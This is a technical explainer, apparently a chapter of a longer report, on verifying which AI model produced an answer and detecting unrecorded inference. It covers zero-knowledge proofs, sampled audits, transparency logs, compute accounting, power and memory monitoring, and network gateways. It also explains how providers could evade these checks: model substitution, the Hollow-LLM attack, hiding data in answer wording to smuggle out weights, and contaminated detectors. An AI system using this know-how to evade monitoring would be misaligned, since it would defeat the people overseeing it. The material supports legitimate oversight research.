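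A regulator could require every chip in a building to attest, including idle ones. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes combining attestation from processors, AI chips and network equipment with tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders can verify. An inspector could then compare the chips that attest with the chips in the building. Much of the technology exists as separate parts, but Aarne says it still needs development and that regulators can't require it without precise standards. Even a complete system would cover only the buildings that inspectors know about.

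## Cryptographic proofs that a given model gave a given answer

A cryptographic proof doesn't require the checker to trust the company that made the chip, as a report from sealed hardware does. The provider uses ordinary chips to produce a file proving that a given model gave a given answer, and anyone can check the file on an ordinary computer. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the model's secret weights beyond the truth of that claim. Producing the proof takes many times as much computing as generating the answer.

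### From a commitment to a checked answer

For the example provider, the procedure would have four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights before it serves anyone.
2. It answers the request and stores the request and the answer.
3. A proving program repeats the computation, records the intermediate values and turns them into a proof.
4. The checker runs a verification program on the commitment, the request, the answer and the proof. The program accepts or rejects.

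Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists four conditions for a proof that a given model gave a given answer. Honest proofs should pass, nobody should be able to forge one, the proof should reveal nothing beyond the claim, and checking it should take far less work than the original computation.

The last condition can be met because a random test exposes almost any error in a large calculation. Most of a model's work is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose matrix A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The provider claims that the product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks two random numbers, say 2 and 5, and adds twice the first row of A to five times the second, which gives (17, 24). Multiplying this row by B gives (253, 294). Combining the rows of C in the same way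 also gives (253, 294), so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would be 299 and the claim would fail.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, known as Freivalds' algorithm. For matrices with 5,120 rows and columns, computing the full product takes about 134 billion multiplications, while the test takes about 79 million. Modern proof systems use more elaborate tests based on the same principle.

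A provider that knew the random numbers in advance could choose errors that cancel out. The proving program therefore commits to all its values first and then computes the random numbers from a hash of those commitments. With this method, the checker doesn't have to ask questions, so a customer can check a proof months later. For steps other than multiplication, the program shows that each pair of input and output values appears in a fixed table. It also uses random masks to hide the weights.

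These tests check for exact equality. Rounding varies in ordinary inference, so provers replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers.

### What FlashProve can do

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. According to Help Net Security, the company's Frontier Red Team built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, so the figures apply fairly directly to the running example, although they used weights that a third party had compressed to 4 bits.

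One H100 with 24 processor cores can prove about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes. Checking it requires no AI chip and takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one. Setup takes about 39 minutes and produces a 6.5-megabyte commitment, which each customer downloads once.

That commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. Solberg (2026) explains in *Sable*, a paper on a rival system, that hiding the weights limits the commitment to 688,127 batches. The speed above comes from batches of 24 requests. If the example provider proved every answer, it would need a new commitment every 1.6 days. A new commitment contains new random numbers, so it presumably looks different even when the weights are the same. An auditor who follows one model for months would then need separate evidence that the weights hadn't changed.

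Anthropic estimates that proving takes 72 times as much chip time as ordinary inference across its test runs, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load. The baseline is the inference software vLLM running Maverick at 8-bit precision on eight H100s. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that this baseline includes only the processing of prompts. Reading text is much faster than writing it, so the ratio is higher than it would be for a real service. In the running example, a 1,000-token proof takes 9.1 chip-seconds and serving a request takes an average of 0.55, so proving takes about 16 times as much chip time as serving. This ratio is lower partly because the 0.55 includes idle time.

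Even a 94-fold overhead is a large improvement. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual overhead of such proofs at 1,000 times or more, and cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (Infobae, 2026) relays two comparisons from Anthropic's technical report. VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Maverick, which FlashProve can do in about nine seconds. Attestable, a company, reports 53 to 77 tokens a second with a different model, but it has not published its code, so outsiders can't reproduce its figures.

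### FlashProve's limits

FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens of request and answer together. The example request would fit, with 24 tokens left over, but the earlier variant with 3,000 hidden reasoning tokens would not. FlashProve works only with mixture-of-experts models, such as Maverick. The proof hides the model's weights but not its architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. Anthropic also warns that someone who measures how long a proof takes to produce might learn something about the weights.

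Under the default policy, according to Solberg, a proof checks only the last token in the window. For a 1,000-token request that includes a 300-token answer, the checker would learn that the last token is the model's first choice after the other 999. The provider could have taken the other 299 answer tokens from any model. An optional policy checks every token of the answer by a looser rule, and Ticong reports that this made no measurable difference to the speed. This is probably because a single pass over the text already produces scores for every position.

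Neither policy checks random sampling, which most chat services use to vary their answers. A provider can also cut an answer short, and the proof for the shorter answer will still pass.

The strength of the guarantee also depends on the software. The team proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments, that the protocol rejects false claims and hides the weights. Most checkers would use a faster C++ verifier, which has no such guarantee, although it has agreed with the slow Lean verifier on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Errors in the proving program matter less to the checker, because a sound verifier would reject the resulting false proofs, but they could expose the provider's weights.

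Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls the code a research artefact and neither maintains it nor accepts contributions. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, says that neither Anthropic nor any other lab currently plans to use it.

### Why ordinary answers fail an exact check

Anthropic's team compared 192 answers from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model. Every answer contained at least one token that differed from the integer model's top-ranked token. Ticong stresses that these mismatches reveal incompatible arithmetic and are not evidence that anyone substituted another model. The team scored these answers but did not run the full proof on them.

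Small disagreements are enough to explain the result. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original preferred different tokens at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If the models disagree independently at 6.8 per cent of positions, the chance that a 300-token answer matches everywhere is

(1 − 0.068)^300 ≈ 7 × 10^−10

or less than one in a billion. Real disagreements cluster where two tokens have nearly equal scores, and a model is probably more certain about its own answers than about the encyclopedia articles in that test. But even if the rate were only 2 per cent, about one answer in 430 would match.

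To pass an exact check, a provider therefore has to serve the integer model to its customers. Otherwise it would constantly fail audits even when it was honest. The looser rule avoids this by accepting some tokens that aren't the model's first choice, but a smaller model's answers would contain many acceptable tokens too. Before relying on the rule, a checker needs to know how often it would pass answers from the models a provider is likely to substitute.

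### Proving the whole answer exactly

Solberg's system, Sable, closes several of FlashProve's gaps by defining an integer model that fixes every rounding step. Its proofs cover all generated tokens, where the model stops and, if the service uses random sampling, the choice of each token. The random seed depends on a number that the customer supplies, so the provider can't choose it. Such an exact check also establishes how the model split its text into tokens. If the model produced "Damascus" as two tokens, a provider that billed for four could not prove the four-token version.

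Sable takes 92.5 seconds on one Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 to prove 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters. That is 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model on the same tokens, depending on the test. This ratio can't be compared directly with FlashProve's 72 to 94 times, because each team chose its own baseline. Solberg concedes that on mixture-of-experts models, FlashProve is 6 to 11 times faster than Sable per active parameter and token.

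Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. This doesn't matter for Maverick, whose weights are public, but a company with secret weights would reveal them in less than a week if it proved 3,000 answers a day. The proofs are also large, at 135 mebibytes for 4,096 tokens, and Solberg considers them suitable for auditors but not for sending with every answer.

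Exact arithmetic also changes the model's answers. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same first-choice token as the 16-bit original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a multiple-choice exam and a set of school mathematics problems. FlashProve ran no such tests on its integer model, according to Solberg, so nobody knows how much worse customers would find it.

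### Checking only part of the computation

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to prove what the servers actually ran, including rounding. Song is an independent researcher, and the project is not Anthropic's. While the model runs, software records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. The provider commits to these records, and a hash then selects blocks at random. For each selected block, the proving program starts from the recorded inputs and shows that the recorded outputs are within the range rounding can explain. Because every block starts from its own recorded inputs, small errors don't build up from one layer to the next.

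The default thresholds are generous. A provider can skip or falsify just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Song defends this on the ground that common kinds of cheating, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, make almost every block wrong. If half the blocks are bad, n random checks all pass with probability 2^−n. But the provider can change something trivial and try again until the hash picks favourable blocks. Song allows for 2^64 attempts and requires the total chance of success to stay below 2^−40:

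2^64 × 2^−n ≤ 2^−40, so n ≥ 104

Song uses 105 samples in each of three groups, 315 in all. Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth raises the total to 2,073 samples, which takes about 6.6 times as much work.

The prototype is still slow. A lighter version, which uses 153 samples and gets its random numbers from outside, needed 450 seconds of chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. The whole proof took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. Song therefore expects providers to prove about 1 per cent of their answers. Proving a full answer from a secret model with 30 billion parameters or more remains future work.

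Anchuri and colleagues give up more certainty to save more time. The provider commits to the execution trace, a list of every value the model's neurons took during the computation. The checker picks a neuron in the output layer and asks for its value, the values that fed into it and the weights between them. If the arithmetic is right, the checker repeats the test on one of the neurons that fed into it, and continues layer by layer until it reaches the input. The complete path ties the answer to the customer's actual input. The researchers first considered testing isolated neurons, but two models often differ noticeably only in their late layers, so a random early neuron would usually pass.

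Producing this evidence takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the method distinguished models with very different behaviour, and several attempts to forge a trace failed. The formal guarantee covers only substitutes that behave very differently from the claimed model, so it wouldn't cover a careful 8-bit copy. The basic version also reveals the weights and values it opens.

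Customers of open models can instead check the provider's computation themselves with Maverick, a system by Merbaum and colleagues (no relation to Meta's model). The provider sends the results of its matrix multiplications along with the answer. The customer's computer checks them with a version of the random test above and does the remaining steps itself. This adds almost no work for the provider. In tests on a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 model over a fast connection (one gigabit a second), a laptop received 7 to 15 verified tokens a second, and a desktop with a consumer graphics card received 24 to 33. The method needs public weights, so it can't replace proofs for closed models.

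### Surprise audits

*IMMACULATE*, by Guo and colleagues, proposes proving only a random sample of requests and combines proofs with tolerance for rounding. An auditor sends requests that look like a customer's, and the provider has to commit to the scores behind each token as it answers. The auditor demands a proof only after the provider has answered, so the provider can't behave well only on the requests it has to prove.

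The proof shows how far the provider's scores were from those of the claimed model at full precision. A single answer is weak evidence, because an honest provider's rounding also causes differences. Over many answers, a substitute model changes the typical distance, and lower precision makes the distances vary more. Guo and colleagues also treat invented tokens as extra steps that the claimed model would not have taken.

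If the provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the proof exposes only 1 per cent of the bad answers, each audit has a 0.1 per cent chance of detecting cheating. About 3,000 audits would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. In a test with vLLM, the method slowed the service by about 1 per cent.

These results assume an honest auditor and a provider that cheats to make money, on at least 10 per cent of requests. A provider that degraded 0.03 per cent of answers, as Anthropic planned to do with Claude Fable 5, would be far below that threshold. Guo and colleagues also exclude providers that would use extra computing power to deceive customers, as a government hiding a training run might. The provider must not be able to recognise the auditor's requests, which is difficult to ensure for the same reasons as in tests from outside.

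### What it would cost

With FlashProve's published speed and proof size, the example provider would face these daily costs (the checking times assume one processor thread per proof):

| | All 10 million requests | A sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip time for proofs | 25,250 H100-hours | 7.6 H100-hours |
| Size of proofs | 188 terabytes | 56 gigabytes |
| Time to check them | 58,000 thread-hours | 17.5 thread-hours |

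To prove every answer, the provider would need about 1,050 H100s running all day, in addition to the 64 that serve customers. The proofs would take up about 60,000 times as much storage as the receipts. Better software may reduce these figures, but proving would have to become many times cheaper before a commercial provider could do it for every answer.

Proving a sample of 3,000 answers each day adds only 0.5 per cent to the 1,536 chip-hours that the provider already rents, assuming it collects the sampled requests into full batches. Proving them one at a time would take 49 chip-hours, or about 3 per cent of the daily total, based on the 58.8 seconds that Merbaum and colleagues cite for a single FlashProve proof. If all 3,000 pass an exact check, at most about 0.1 per cent of that day's answers are likely to be false, by the sampling formula for reruns. Sampling also solves the problem of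 worn-out commitments, because one commitment would last about 15 years at 125 full batches a day.

However, the provider doesn't know which requests the auditor will choose, so it has to serve all 10 million from the integer model, which could take far more compute than the proofs. Solberg wrote serving software for Sable's integer model and compared it with an 8-bit floating-point version on the same chip. With 32 long requests at once, the integer model produced 58 per cent as many answer tokens per second. At that rate, the example provider would need about 110 chips instead of 64. That is about 1,100 extra chip-hours a day, compared with 7.6 for the proofs. Solberg attributes part of the gap to the floating-point version's software, which others have had more time to tune, so the penalty could be much smaller. Methods that accept rounding differences avoid this extra compute but give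 less precise guarantees.

An outsider needs the model's weights to rerun a request, but not to check a proof. With FlashProve, the checker still needs the text of the request and the answer, so an auditor who samples customers' traffic would have to read their messages. In audits like those of Guo and colleagues, the auditor writes the requests and so doesn't have to read customers' messages.

### What a valid proof leaves open

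A customer may not have the complete request either. Song points out that systems such as FlashProve don't account for hidden system prompts or hidden reasoning. If the provider adds 500 tokens of secret instructions, a customer who knows only its own 700 tokens can't check the answer. FlashProve-Next aims to solve this by including hidden prompts in the commitment. An exact check of every token would probably have exposed the steering vectors in Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5, because the altered answers would not match the committed model. It would not have exposed added instructions unless the checker knew what the prompt should contain.

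The commitment also doesn't show whether the weights are those of the advertised model. A provider could commit to a worse model's weights from the start and still produce a valid proof for every answer. To check for this, an auditor can test the model through the same service and demand proofs for the test answers. Those proofs link the test results to the commitment, and later proofs show that customers' answers come from the same weights. For an open model, the provider could reveal the secret random numbers used in the commitment so that anyone can check that it contains the published weights.

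A model's size can overstate the work it requires. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider fills much of a nominally large model with zeros or simple patterns. The answers still come from the committed weights, but the server can skip most of the arithmetic. If Maverick were built this way, a regulator who multiplied its 17 billion active parameters by the token count would overestimate the computation. A valid proof also doesn't show when or on which chips the original computation ran, since the provider produces the proof afterwards and can use other machines. Proofs can support the token counts and the model's identity in a compute estimate, but chip-seconds must be measured separately.

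Exame notes that a tampered answer can reach the user before the check fails. A company that lets an AI system make payments or change software might therefore have to wait for the proof before the system acts, and a single FlashProve proof takes about a minute to produce.

Anthropic suggests that regulators could use proofs to enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. For each proved request, a regulator could check the commitment against a list of approved ones. The proofs can't show compliance with other rules, such as who may use the model, because that depends on facts outside the computation. A provider could also prove all 10 million recorded answers and still run an unapproved model on other chips without recording it.

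## Finding inferences that left no receipt

A checker who reruns a request, reads a hardware report or verifies a proof starts from a receipt, so they never examine an inference without one. Numbering the receipts doesn't reveal these inferences, because the provider numbers only the receipts it writes.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, acknowledge this weakness in their own system. Their system reruns logged answers to look for attackers who smuggle a model's weights out of a data centre by hiding them in its answers. It fails if an attacker can send answers out without logging them, or log a harmless answer in place of the real one.

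A log is complete if it contains every inference that took place. To test this, a checker needs evidence that exists even when the provider writes no receipt. Customers' own records are the easiest to get but cover the fewest inferences. The capacity of the chips allows a broader but rougher check. A recording of all traffic in and out of the data centre would be the strongest evidence, but nobody has built the full system needed to make one.

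Baker and colleagues divide the work of verifying an AI agreement into four subgoals:

| Subgoal | What inspectors must establish | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The declared work is reported accurately | The 10 million receipts are true |
| 1B | The declared work follows the rules | Maverick had any approval it needed |
| 2A | Declared data centres do no undeclared work | The 64 chips ran nothing without a receipt |
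| 2B | There are no undeclared data centres | The provider has no other chips |

Checks on individual receipts serve subgoal 1A. A missing receipt falls under 2A if the inference ran on chips that the inspectors know about, and under 2B if it ran elsewhere. Baker and colleagues argue that a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a rational cheater will target the subgoal where detection is least likely.

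### Transparency logs

A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but can't alter or remove them unnoticed. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates websites use to prove their identity. *Right to History* (2026) notes that it now protects billions of certificates.

The log is a hash tree. If it has four receipts with hashes a, b, c and d, the operator hashes these in pairs to get H(a, b) and H(c, d), then hashes those two results together to get a single value, the root. The operator signs and publishes the root and the number of entries. Changing any receipt would change the root.

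A customer who holds the third receipt can check that it is in the log without downloading the rest. The operator sends d and H(a, b). The customer computes c from the receipt, combines it with d, combines the result with H(a, b), and compares the final value with the published root. This inclusion proof takes two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Ten million is between 2^23 and 2^24, so a proof for a log of that many entries needs about 24 hashes, or 768 bytes.

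The operator must also show that it only adds entries to the log. If the log has 10 million receipts on Monday and 20 million on Tuesday, the operator supplies a short list of hashes from which anyone can compute both days' roots. This consistency proof shows that Monday's log is the beginning of Tuesday's. An operator that had deleted or edited one of Monday's receipts could not produce the proof.

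A dishonest operator could instead keep two versions of the log, showing customers one that contains their receipts and the regulator a shorter one. Each version would pass every test on its own, so customers and regulators have to compare the signed roots they received to catch this. Two different roots signed by the operator for the same number of entries are proof of cheating that it can hardly deny. *VCT* (2026), which describes a system for keeping verifiable transcripts of chatbot conversations, uses the same idea on a smaller scale by having one user's devices compare what the service has shown each of them.

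Inclusion proofs also can't show a regulator whether a search of the log returned every matching receipt. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that if 20 receipts match and the operator returns ten, all ten will pass. The paper suggests sending every receipt to several independent logs, so that one dishonest operator can't hide it. In the example, the regulator could also download the full 3 gigabytes a day and recompute the root.

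These checks catch deletion. They catch omission only if someone outside the company holds a receipt and looks for it. That can be quite effective for ordinary customers. If customers check a random 1 per cent of receipts and the provider leaves 300 out of the log, the chance that nobody notices is

0.99^300 ≈ 5%

If the law required a receipt with every answer, customers could also report answers that came without one.

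Nobody will complain about a missing receipt if the user is the provider's own staff, one of its AI agents or a customer colluding with the provider. Internal inference in Dean and Larsen's sense, such as coding agents and the trial runs of reinforcement learning, is all of this kind, and it matters most in an agreement to pace AI development. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that a company keep its inference records in its own hash tree. Its internal systems would store the hashes they encounter and later check that the records still exist. This could expose an intruder or a dishonest employee who deletes records, but not a company that controls all of those systems.

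### Comparing the receipts with what the chips could do

Internal inference takes up chip time even when it leaves no receipt. In capacity accounting, also called compute accounting, a checker adds up the recorded work and compares it with what the chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal result, in which a company verifies all of its workloads and shows that together they use the full capacity of its data centres, leaving no room for a forbidden training run.

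Real services come nowhere near that. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have cloud providers calculate each customer's computing as

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, so at full utilisation the example provider's chips could do

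10^15 × 86,400 × 64 ≈ 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP a day

The receipts account for 3.4 × 10^20, or about 6 per cent.

Serving a model normally leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, so the other 94 per cent does not show that the provider is hiding inferences. To write one token for each of the 87 requests on a server, the chips must first read the weights from memory. Suppose the 87 tokens together need half of Maverick's weights, which is 200 gigabytes at 8 bits. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so eight of them take about 7.5 milliseconds. In that time they could do 6 × 10^13 FLOP, but the 87 tokens need only 3 × 10^12, or 5 per cent. The provider also needs spare capacity for busy hours.

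Baker and colleagues say that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. A figure of 6 per cent could therefore come from an honest provider or from one that trains a secret model every night.

One of their three methods is to count chip-hours and assume that the declared work ran at a given utilisation:

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

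The result depends heavily on the assumption:

| Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours accounted for | Unexplained, out of 1,536 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 189 | 1,347 |
| 10% | 944 | 592 |
| 8% | 1,181 | 355 |
| 6.15% | 1,536 | 0 |

Inspectors will accuse honest providers if they assume too high a utilisation figure, and give cheats room to hide work if they assume one that is too low. Baker and colleagues suggest using the best utilisation that similar services have achieved, and helping inefficient providers to reach it, perhaps with compensation.

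The declared FLOP can also be wrong for innocent reasons. During training, chips often repeat calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) gives the example of an operator that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. Inference involves much less of this repetition, so its totals are easier to reconcile, as long as the receipts list the tokens rejected from a draft model.

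### Measurements that narrow the gap

**Throughput.** Inspectors can test a server's throughput instead of assuming its utilisation. Suppose they run the provider's own software on one of its servers, send it requests like those in the log, and find that it can answer 20 a second. If the log shows an average of 14.5 a second per server, the receipts account for 72.5 per cent of the chip time, and 422 chip-hours a day remain unexplained.

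Some of those hours will be quiet periods at night, but they could contain a lot of hidden work. Training uses far more of a chip's arithmetic capacity than serving does, and Baker and colleagues report that developers commonly reach about 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, 422 chip-hours allow 7.6 × 10^20 FLOP of training, more than twice the FLOP in all the declared requests. A provider hiding work also gains by making its servers look slow in the test, so inspectors should compare the result with similar services.

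An eight-chip server running Maverick has enough spare memory for a second model over half Maverick's size. The server has 640 gigabytes of chip memory. Maverick's 8-bit weights take up 400 gigabytes, and the stored intermediate results for 87 requests of 1,000 tokens take up about 17, which leaves more than 220 gigabytes free.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how inspectors could check whether a server's memory is secretly in use. They fill the memory with random data that can't be compressed, then request randomly chosen pieces and time the replies. If the space has been used for something else, the server must fetch the piece from another machine, which takes one to two microseconds instead of about a tenth of one. Filling the working memory of a whole group of servers takes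 tens of minutes. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a lighter version, in which requests arrive at random times while the chip continues its other work. According to the working paper, nobody has yet shown that such a test can tell one server's memory from another's over a network. Most existing methods need a probe very close to the memory.

Inspectors can measure a chip's power draw without the provider's help. Baker and colleagues consider estimating the number of operations from these readings, but the energy per operation varies with number format, clock speed and temperature. They also consider checking whether the pattern of power use matches the declared work.

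Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested the pattern method on one Nvidia H200. He clamped a sensor around the chip's power cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, serving a model or training one. He fitted a detector to the idle and serving periods only, so it needs no examples of cheating and flags anything that doesn't look like permitted work. Detectors trained on examples of cheating can do badly on unfamiliar disguises, and Kimpson cites one whose success rate fell to 43 per cent.

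Kimpson's detector found all 188 periods of training hidden among ordinary serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, it depends on a good reference recording. When he left idle time out of the reference, the detector raised alarms almost continuously while the chip was idle, which at least showed that something was wrong. When the reference contained training, the detector could miss hidden training with no sign of a problem. Inspectors can test for this by running known training on the chip, but Kimpson found that a contaminated detector can pass that test too. He used a small model of 168 million parameters and did not test the detector against an operator that adapts its methods to it.

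Memory tests and power patterns don't help much if the provider uses the declared model for undeclared requests. The model's weights are already in memory, and serving undeclared requests should produce the same power pattern as serving declared ones. A throughput test can reveal the undeclared requests only if their volume is large compared with the test's uncertainty.

### Recording everything that crosses the boundary

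An answer is useless to anyone outside the data centre until it leaves the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose putting a gateway on every cable that connects a data centre's AI servers to the outside world. The inspectors would receive hashes of all the traffic but none of its content. The system would work as follows:

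1. A customer's request arrives encrypted, and the data centre's front end decrypts it as usual. The request then passes through the gateway on its way to the servers, and the answer passes through on its way back.
2. The gateway overwrites technical fields in each packet that someone could use to carry a hidden message. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry one.
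3. The gateway hashes the content of each group of packets and sends the hashes to the inspectors.
4. The operator stores the content and keeps a list of which requests and answers belong to which hash.
5. Weeks or months later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The operator must send the matching content to a secure facility, which hashes it again and reruns the work.

The gateway writes a hash for an answer whether or not the provider writes a receipt, so inspectors can sample unrecorded answers too. If each answer had its own hash and a million of 11 million answers had no receipt, 32 random picks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. With 10,000 unrecorded answers among 10 million, inspectors would need about 3,000 picks for the same chance, as they would for false receipts. An operator that can't produce the content for a chosen hash fails the check.

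Neither side has to trust the other's chips. The two sides jointly generate the random numbers that the gateway uses to overwrite packet fields. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result. The operator also needs to know that the inspectors' equipment sends out only hashes. A passive splitter, made of fused optical fibres, gives the operator a copy of everything on the inspectors' line, so the operator can recompute the hashes and compare them with those sent.

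Storage should be affordable. Chat services often send each token in its own message of about 200 bytes. At that size, the example provider's answers come to 600 gigabytes a day, 200 times the size of its receipts. A year of answers would fit on eight 28-terabyte hard disks, which would cost about €4,000 at the price Cankaya and colleagues give. For a data centre with 100,000 chips, they estimate that disks would cost at most €22.5 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the data centre.

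Short messages are a privacy problem because inspectors could guess a single token by hashing every possibility. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could work out a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or computing each hash over many packets.

### From a hash to a verdict

Cankaya also wrote the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's working paper, which develops the later stages of the process. The checking would take place inside the operator's data centre, so that even the sampled content never leaves the building. The facility would contain at least three small, isolated groups of computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. Each group would receive the same data, reassemble the request and answer, rerun the model and check the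 rules. The facility would release a result only if the groups agreed. Normally, that result would consist only of the hashes that the inspectors had chosen.

The check can fail in three ways, each with its own consequence:

- If the operator can't supply content that matches the hash, it has failed outright.
- If the rerun gives a different answer, the operator may have misreported the work, or there may be a technical fault. Either calls for an investigation.
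- If the groups of computers disagree with one another, the facility releases nothing, and the disagreement is investigated by both sides.

The gateway provides evidence for Baker and colleagues' subgoals 1A and 2A. The working paper's facility also provides evidence for 1B, because it can check whether a model was on an approved list or what its answers were for. Neither design addresses 2B.

The gateway records only what leaves the data centre, so it would miss trial runs used to train a new model if the company kept everything inside. The company would still have to bring the finished model out to use it elsewhere, and a 400-gigabyte file would leave many hashes that the company would have to explain. Until then, only capacity accounting or monitoring inside the data centre could reveal the work. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that log the data passing between chips, but the most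 thorough versions would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

The gateway must also be the only way for data to leave. Radio signals and power lines can carry data, so the design needs guards, sensors and inspections. According to the working paper, holding these hidden channels below a few kilobits a second is much more realistic than eliminating them. The paper's goal is for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

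These designs come from two papers that share some authors, and neither paper reports a working device. Cankaya and colleagues note that stock exchanges already use similar network taps to record trades. They expect a small demonstration to take a few engineers a few months.

### The burden of exact replay

Inspectors can accept an answer as the result of declared work only if the facility can reproduce it. Ordinary reruns allow for small rounding differences, and a dishonest operator could use that tolerance to hide a message in the answer's wording. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that such messages could still carry about 0.1 bits per token after checking. In a data centre with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, that adds up to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

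At the same rate, the example provider could hide about 37 megabytes of data a day. With four bytes per token, that is enough for about 30,000 hidden answers of 300 tokens, or 0.3 per cent of its declared traffic. Compression would allow more. This is the worst case, in which the provider uses every answer to carry hidden data.

According to the working paper, exact replay is still possible if the operator records everything that affects rounding: the type of chip, the exact weights, how the work is divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the number of requests changes during normal service, so the operator mainly has to log one extra whole number for each pass through the model. Unlike EigenAI, this method wouldn't need custom arithmetic routines.

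The facility then has to imitate that arithmetic, possibly on different chips. Cankaya has written software that does this, but describes it as an unoptimised proof of concept. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip can take about 10,000 times as much computation as using a real one. Rerunning 3,000 of the example requests normally takes less than half a chip-hour, but with that overhead it would take about 4,600 chip-hours, three times what the provider rents in a day. Imitating only the rounding may take much less computation. The facility could also use the same type of chip as the operator without trusting it. It would give the chip the request but not the recorded answer, so a rigged chip couldn't just repeat that answer.

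Some traffic has nothing to do with inference, such as engineers logging in to repair servers and management software constantly exchanging messages with those servers. The working paper leaves open whether an operator could explain all the outgoing data from the incoming data. If it can't, inspectors will need separate rules for the unexplained data.

### False alarms

A mismatch doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a chip failure or an error in the checking software. The agreement won't last long if inspectors treat every fault as a violation, but a cheat can blame the equipment if they accept every excuse.

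If Kimpson's rate of one alarm in 8.8 hours held for each of the example provider's 64 chips, inspectors would get about 175 alarms a day. One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably, but the calculation shows why a system that works well on one chip may be unusable in a data centre. Inspectors could treat a power alarm as a reason to sample more receipts from the hour when it occurred, instead of as evidence of a violation.

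Inspectors can also judge a provider's excuses more easily if they know how often hardware normally fails. Cankaya and colleagues use Meta's records from training Llama 3 to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours or so. At that rate, the example provider should have about one a month. If it blamed missing answers on broken chips several times a week, inspectors would have good reason to investigate.

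Under the working paper's proposal, both sides would test the system before relying on it, so that they know which faults to expect, and agree in advance on how an investigation proceeds. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification, followed by a focused investigation and then more intrusive checks. If those don't settle the matter, inspectors could demand a temporary shutdown of the chips concerned or impose partial penalties.

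### Undeclared data centres

A provider can evade the monitoring of its declared chips by running inference on chips the inspectors don't know about. Cankaya and colleagues say their gateway doesn't address this. Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from the factory until their destruction and inspecting a random sample to confirm where they are. Chips sold before tracking began would be harder to account for. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies could provide further evidence, since building and running a large data centre involves many people.

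These methods are meant for large violations. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to the use of thousands of chips over several months, so a hidden cluster of 64 chips would be far too small to count. That may be acceptable in a treaty about training the most powerful models, but it is a problem for a regulator who wants an accurate total of one company's model usage. For public services, the regulator can fall back on customers, who can report an answer that came without a receipt, or a receipt that isn't in the log, even if they don't know where the chips are.

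## Who keeps the records and how far cloud providers can be trusted

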